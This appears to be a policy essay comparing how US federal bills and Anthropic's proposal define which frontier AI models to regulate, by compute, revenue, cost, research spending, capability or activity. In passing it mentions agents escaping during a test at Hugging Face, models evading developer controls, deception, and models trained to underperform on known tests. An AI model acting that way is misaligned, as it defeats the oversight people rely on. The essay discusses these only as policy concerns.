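Sacks would be right about a threshold based on compute alone, because a well-funded start-up can afford a training run of 10^25 FLOP, which Jack Clark roughly estimates would cost $7 million to $10 million. But Anthropic's condition on company size would exempt almost all start-ups. A start-up with $25 million in annual AI revenue that tripled every year would take three years to pass $500 million, and compliance would then take a much smaller share of its revenue. A hypothetical compliance cost of $5 million a year would be 10% of revenue for a company that earns $50 million, but 1% for one that earns $500 million.

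The objection would be much stronger if the October draft left out company size. 24/7 Wall St. describes the draft as classifying models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems and does not mention a company-size condition. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework, so the draft probably keeps the condition in some form.

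The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is also weaker than it looks. If McCandlish is right that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, a model can be among the most capable with a small fraction of the compute used in the largest runs.

Both sides have commercial interests. Sacks co-founded Craft Ventures, a firm that invests in start-ups. Anthropic can easily afford the duties it proposes, and cheaper, more specialised models compete with its own. In October 2025, when Sacks was still at the White House, he accused the company of pursuing "regulatory capture", in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He later said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's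 Dario Amodei*) replies that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing does not have to end in capture. The exemption for small companies also makes it less plausible that the proposal is meant to drive them out of business.

Anthropic's self-interest is easier to see in the limits on enforcement. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court before it could block a model. The draft would require the court to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. Anthropic has since said it will revise the draft's language on overriding state laws.

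The size condition also adds misses, because a rule that requires two conditions misses every model that fails either of them. If two of ten hazardous models are below the compute line, three come from companies that are too small, and one model is in both groups, the combined rule misses four. Neither a small laboratory that trained a dangerous model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP nor a large company whose models all took less than 10^25 FLOP would have any duties.

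Anthropic's framework would cover more models than California's law does within the companies it applies to. The six-monthly risk report would have to cover every model the developer offers to outsiders, however small, and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. If a covered company distilled a dangerous model down to 3 × 10^24 FLOP, it would still have to discuss the distilled model in the report. The Center for Data Innovation lists other ways to derive a cheap model from an expensive one, such as storing its parameters less precisely, and the report would cover models made in those ways too.

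A company could try to avoid the rule through its accounting. For example, a software company that earns $12 billion from office programs that include an AI assistant has to decide how much of that revenue is "AI-derived". If it attributes 4% to the assistant, the total is $480 million, just below the threshold. The alternative condition makes avoidance harder, since the company would also have to keep its research spending below $1 billion. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and a federal bill would need a similar rule to stop a company from moving its AI business into a small subsidiary.

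### Revenue, training costs and research spending

The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft released in the House of Representatives in June, stays closer to California's approach and uses the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish safety frameworks and undergo independent audits. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also adds a revenue threshold to the definition of a "frontier developer". California's definition has no revenue threshold, so a developer with little revenue could have some duties in California but none under the federal draft.

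Seven weeks after the draft appeared, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act, according to the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Restrepo (2026) reports in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that the July version kept the threshold at 10^26 FLOP but allowed officials to change it by regulation. Unlike California's officials, they could respond to better algorithms without new legislation. Only the very largest developers would have the heaviest duty, which is to hire a licensed verification organisation.

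Hashim reports that the July bill would have overridden state frontier AI laws such as SB 53. Trahan's revised version leaves stronger state laws in place, which makes a badly placed federal threshold less harmful. If federal law replaced the state laws, a model below the federal threshold would face no frontier rules, but under the revised bill a state could still cover that model by setting a lower threshold.

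Another bill uses the cost of training as its trigger. *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* (James, 2026) reports that the bill covers models that cost $100 million or more to train and that the Department of Homeland Security could fine companies up to $20 million a day. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) names Representative Ted Lieu as a sponsor and says the department could order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. At Clark's rough prices, $100 million buys between 1 × 10^26 and 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Like the cost floor in SB 1047, this threshold would correspond to more compute as prices fall.

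Cost also depends on accounting methods. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of chips and uses them all for a four-month training run. The chips add $67 million to the cost of the run if the company spreads the purchase over five years, but $111 million, which exceeds the threshold, if it spreads the purchase over three. Regulators would need to specify how to calculate cost, including whether to count failed experiments and researchers' salaries.

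James adds that the bill exempts incidents that happen during red-teaming. A broad definition of red-teaming could exempt an incident like the one at Hugging Face, even if the model cost far more than $100 million.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan have argued for regulating companies rather than individual models, with spending on AI research as a possible trigger. Such a trigger would not depend on how a developer divides its compute among models. This matters more if Kaplan is right that a developer can stay at the frontier without any training run above 10^26 FLOP, because research spending would reflect the experiments and other work that such a developer relies on. The trigger would also identify a company before it has a dangerous model, which suits duties such as protecting its computers against theft.

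In July 2025, Anthropic proposed triggers based on company finances. They would have covered developers with $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. By 2026 it had raised the revenue figure to $500 million, dropped capital spending and added a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A company with $200 million in revenue would have qualified under the earlier proposal, but would now qualify only if it spent more than $1 billion on AI research and trained a model above the compute threshold.

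The compute line removes some false alarms. A carmaker might spend $1.5 billion a year on software for self-driving cars without building a model that could help someone make a weapon. But a trigger based on research spending alone would miss a small team that fine-tuned someone else's model for hacking, however dangerous the result was.

Companies have some reason not to understate their research spending, because investors often welcome such spending and the United States gives tax credits for it. Spending on *AI* research is harder to measure, since ordinary accounts do not separate it from other research. A company that spends just over $1 billion could get below that amount by reclassifying some engineers as product staff, but this would do little for a company that spends $5 billion.

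### Tests of what a model can do

The Center for Data Innovation wants Congress to stop defining frontier models by a numerical threshold. It proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, write a definition based on the capabilities that matter for catastrophic risks and update it as the technology changes. CAISI would consult the industry throughout.

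Such a definition can be relative or absolute. A relative definition compares a model with the best models available, as the European Union's AI Act does. An absolute one describes something the model can do, such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software without help. An earlier model bill from the advocacy group CAIP used both. Its higher tier, as thezvi quotes it in *RTFB*, would have covered systems that either had a capability posing major security risks or came very near the frontier. The absolute definition suits a law about hazard better, since a model cannot drop out of it when rivals improve. The relative definition is useful for flagging models whose abilities nobody understands yet.

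An absolute definition requires much more preparation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for giving far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on its threshold definitions and methods of measurement. Policymakers would have to develop most of what is missing. A law that adopted the Center for Data Innovation's idea could have the same problem, since companies would not know whether it covered them until CAISI finished its definition.

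A capability trigger is also circular. If the law requires developers to test only models with dangerous capabilities, someone must test a model to find out whether the law requires a test. A developer that has never tried its model on hacking tasks could truthfully say that it knows of no dangerous capability.

Defenders of compute thresholds can reasonably reply that compute could be used to select which models to test. Under CAIP's model bill, which worked roughly this way, a system that used at least 10^24 FLOP in its final training run would by default have been of "medium concern", and its capabilities could have moved it into a higher tier.

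The compute threshold can be lower if the first test is cheap. In an invented example, developers train 300 models a year above 10^24 FLOP, 100 of them above 10^25, and a full evaluation costs $2 million. Fully evaluating the 100 larger models would cost $200 million. Screening all 300 with a short $20,000 test would cost $6 million, and if 15 models did well enough to need the full evaluation, that would add $30 million. The total of $36 million is less than a fifth of the cost of the other plan, and regulators would check three times as many models. Screening would still save money if these figures were quite different, but it requires a short test that dangerous models rarely fail to trigger.

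Some of the models chosen for screening would still be false alarms. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a legal commentary, explains that training on images and audio as well as text can take more calculations than training on text alone. A model may therefore cross a compute threshold because of the kinds of data it handles. With an inexpensive first test, these false alarms would do little harm.

Besides training a model to do badly on a known test, a developer could give it too little time and too few tools to show what it can do, or choose a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's June framework warns of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that the government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones to developers at random. Hashim reports that the October draft has no standards or licensing for evaluators, who could certify themselves. He quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who expects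 auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits.

Another kind of trigger depends on the harm experts expect a model to cause. Anthropic's October draft would let the government block a model that posed a risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026). The risk would also have to be foreseeable and imminent, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny.

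This test sets a minimum size for the harm but no minimum probability. An expected-harm threshold would multiply the two:

expected harm = probability of the event × damage if it happens

A model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $2 billion in damage has an expected harm of $2 million. One with a 1 in 3 chance of causing $900 million has an expected harm of $300 million, 150 times as much. Only the first could cause enough damage to meet the October draft's test, and a court might well decide that harm with so small a chance of occurring was not imminent. The draft could therefore leave the government unable to block either model.

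Expected harm is a better measure in principle, but it depends on probabilities that nobody can estimate well for events that have never happened. It also measures risk instead of hazard, so it would change with the developer's safeguards and customers. It is therefore a reasonable basis for an order to stop using a model, but a poor way to decide which developers must investigate their models.

### Internal use, automated research, inference and open release

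The simplest activity-based trigger for AI is release to the public, but several proposals would set an earlier one. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), one of the signatories, a coalition of advocacy groups asked senators for mandatory independent evaluations. The groups wanted more examination of models before both internal and external deployment.

The reason for a trigger based on internal use is that a company can use its most capable model internally for months before outsiders see it. Employees may give the model access to source code, computer networks and the training of other models. Such a trigger would also cover a model that never goes on sale.

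Regulators would have to define when internal use begins, because developers save and try out many partly trained versions of a model. Counting every trial as use could require a company to run hundreds of evaluations a year. But if use began only when the company declared the model ready, it could use the model for months of ordinary work and call that research. A workable rule might apply when anyone outside the training and testing teams can use the model, or when the model first gets access to the company's own systems.

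Even that would have come too late for the Hugging Face incident, because the agents escaped during a test. A rule on test safety would have to apply earlier.

Anthropic and some lawmakers also want to regulate automated AI research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published alongside the framework, Anthropic argues that AI systems that do AI research could amplify the dangers from biology, hacking and loss of control. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft, would allow CAISI to limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, or how much goes into developing them, and to require a set level of human oversight. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) conclude in *The strongest AI bills yet* that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

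A rule triggered by any use of AI in research would cover almost every developer, since most programmers now use AI to write some code. A narrower trigger would depend on how much a system does without human review, such as whether it can choose an experiment, run it and change the next model. Companies could get around this trigger by having a person approve every step without reading it. Inspectors could look for that by checking how long approvals took and how often the reviewer refused one.

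Some critics would prefer to count inference, the computation a model uses when it answers, but the total is a poor guide to danger. Generating one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. A thousand agents that each generate 50 tokens a second for 30 days would produce 1.3 × 10^11 tokens:

(2 × 10^11) × (1.3 × 10^11) = 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP

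Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a month would take about 386,000 such agents. A thousand agents attacking a hospital would stay far below that threshold, while a popular chatbot could exceed it by helping millions of people with homework. Counting the text that agents read would raise the totals without changing the comparison much. A limit on the compute one customer can devote to one task would be more useful, although an attacker could split the work among several accounts.

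The open release of weights is a better trigger, because anyone can see it and the developer cannot reverse it. A duty to test before posting the weights would cover capable models below 10^25 FLOP, such as DeepSeek's R1, if the law applied to the company. It would also cover thousands of harmless models that students and hobbyists post, so it would need a cheap screening test or a low compute threshold below which it did not apply. Developers outside the country could ignore it.

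The three main federal bills regulate different activities. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act published an outline on 19 November, promising emergency powers over dangerous models and a floor for state laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The table's other details on the two newer bills come from Hashim and colleagues.

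| Bill | Models it is aimed at | What sets off the main check | Who does the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Above 10^26 FLOP in the July version, adjustable by regulation, with duties that rise with the developer's size | Being a very large frontier developer, in the July version | Independent verification organisations |
| MONITOR Act | "Advanced" models | Release, which needs prior approval | Independent verification organisations |
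| SAFE AI Act | "Frontier" models | Internal or external deployment | Government evaluators inside the company |

A law with an activity trigger must still define which models it covers. MONITOR's licence and SAFE's tests would be unworkable if they applied to every small model that a university trained, so the bills' scope will depend heavily on the definitions of "advanced" and "frontier". If both bills adopted 10^26 FLOP, they would miss the same models as California's law, but impose stricter duties for models above the threshold. Financial regulators' experience with activity-based rules also suggests that someone needs clear authority to act, which all three bills would give to the Commerce Department.

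### One model under each proposal

A hypothetical model took 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It is very good at hacking tasks and average at everything else. Its developer has $2 billion in annual revenue and uses the model only internally.

| Trigger | Would it cover the model? |
|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP (California, the House draft, the July FRONTIER Act) | No. The model is at 40% of the line, and the company's revenue makes no difference |
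| 10^25 FLOP and a large company (Anthropic) | Yes, if more than $500 million of the revenue comes from AI or the company spends more than $1 billion on AI research |
| Training cost of $100 million (Lieu's bill) | Probably not. At Clark's prices the run cost $28 million to $40 million |
| Research spending of $1 billion | Only if the company spends that much, which its revenue does not settle |
| Overall capability close to the best models | Probably not, because it is average outside hacking |
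| Dangerous ability in hacking | Yes, once someone has tested it |
| Approval before release (MONITOR) | No, while the company keeps it internal |
| Tests before internal use (SAFE) | Yes, if the definition of a frontier model extends down to 4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Open release of weights | No |

Anthropic's proposal would cover this model but might do little about it for some time. The developer would have to publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and risks, only when it released the model for general access. The risk report would include the model if it was substantially riskier than the ones the developer sells, but the report comes out only every six months. The outside evaluator would have a right to examine the developer's most capable models, which might not include one of average overall ability.

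If the model broke into another company's systems, Anthropic's incident rule might not require a report either. Its definition of a critical safety incident largely repeats SB 53's, except that the theft of a covered model's weights would count even if nobody was hurt. A break-in that caused no injuries or catastrophic damage would raise the same doubts about deception and increased risk as the Hugging Face incident, so lowering the compute threshold would not settle whether the developer had to report it.

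The SAFE AI Act addresses the danger most directly, because government evaluators would test a model's hacking ability before employees could use it. But most of the bill's measures, including the tests, would start 18 months after it passed, though the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. If Congress passed it in January 2027, testing would begin in July 2028. By then, if algorithmic efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 to 3 a year, a developer could match the invented model with between 8 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. A definition of "frontier" that started at 4 × 10^25 FLOP when the bill passed would miss that model.
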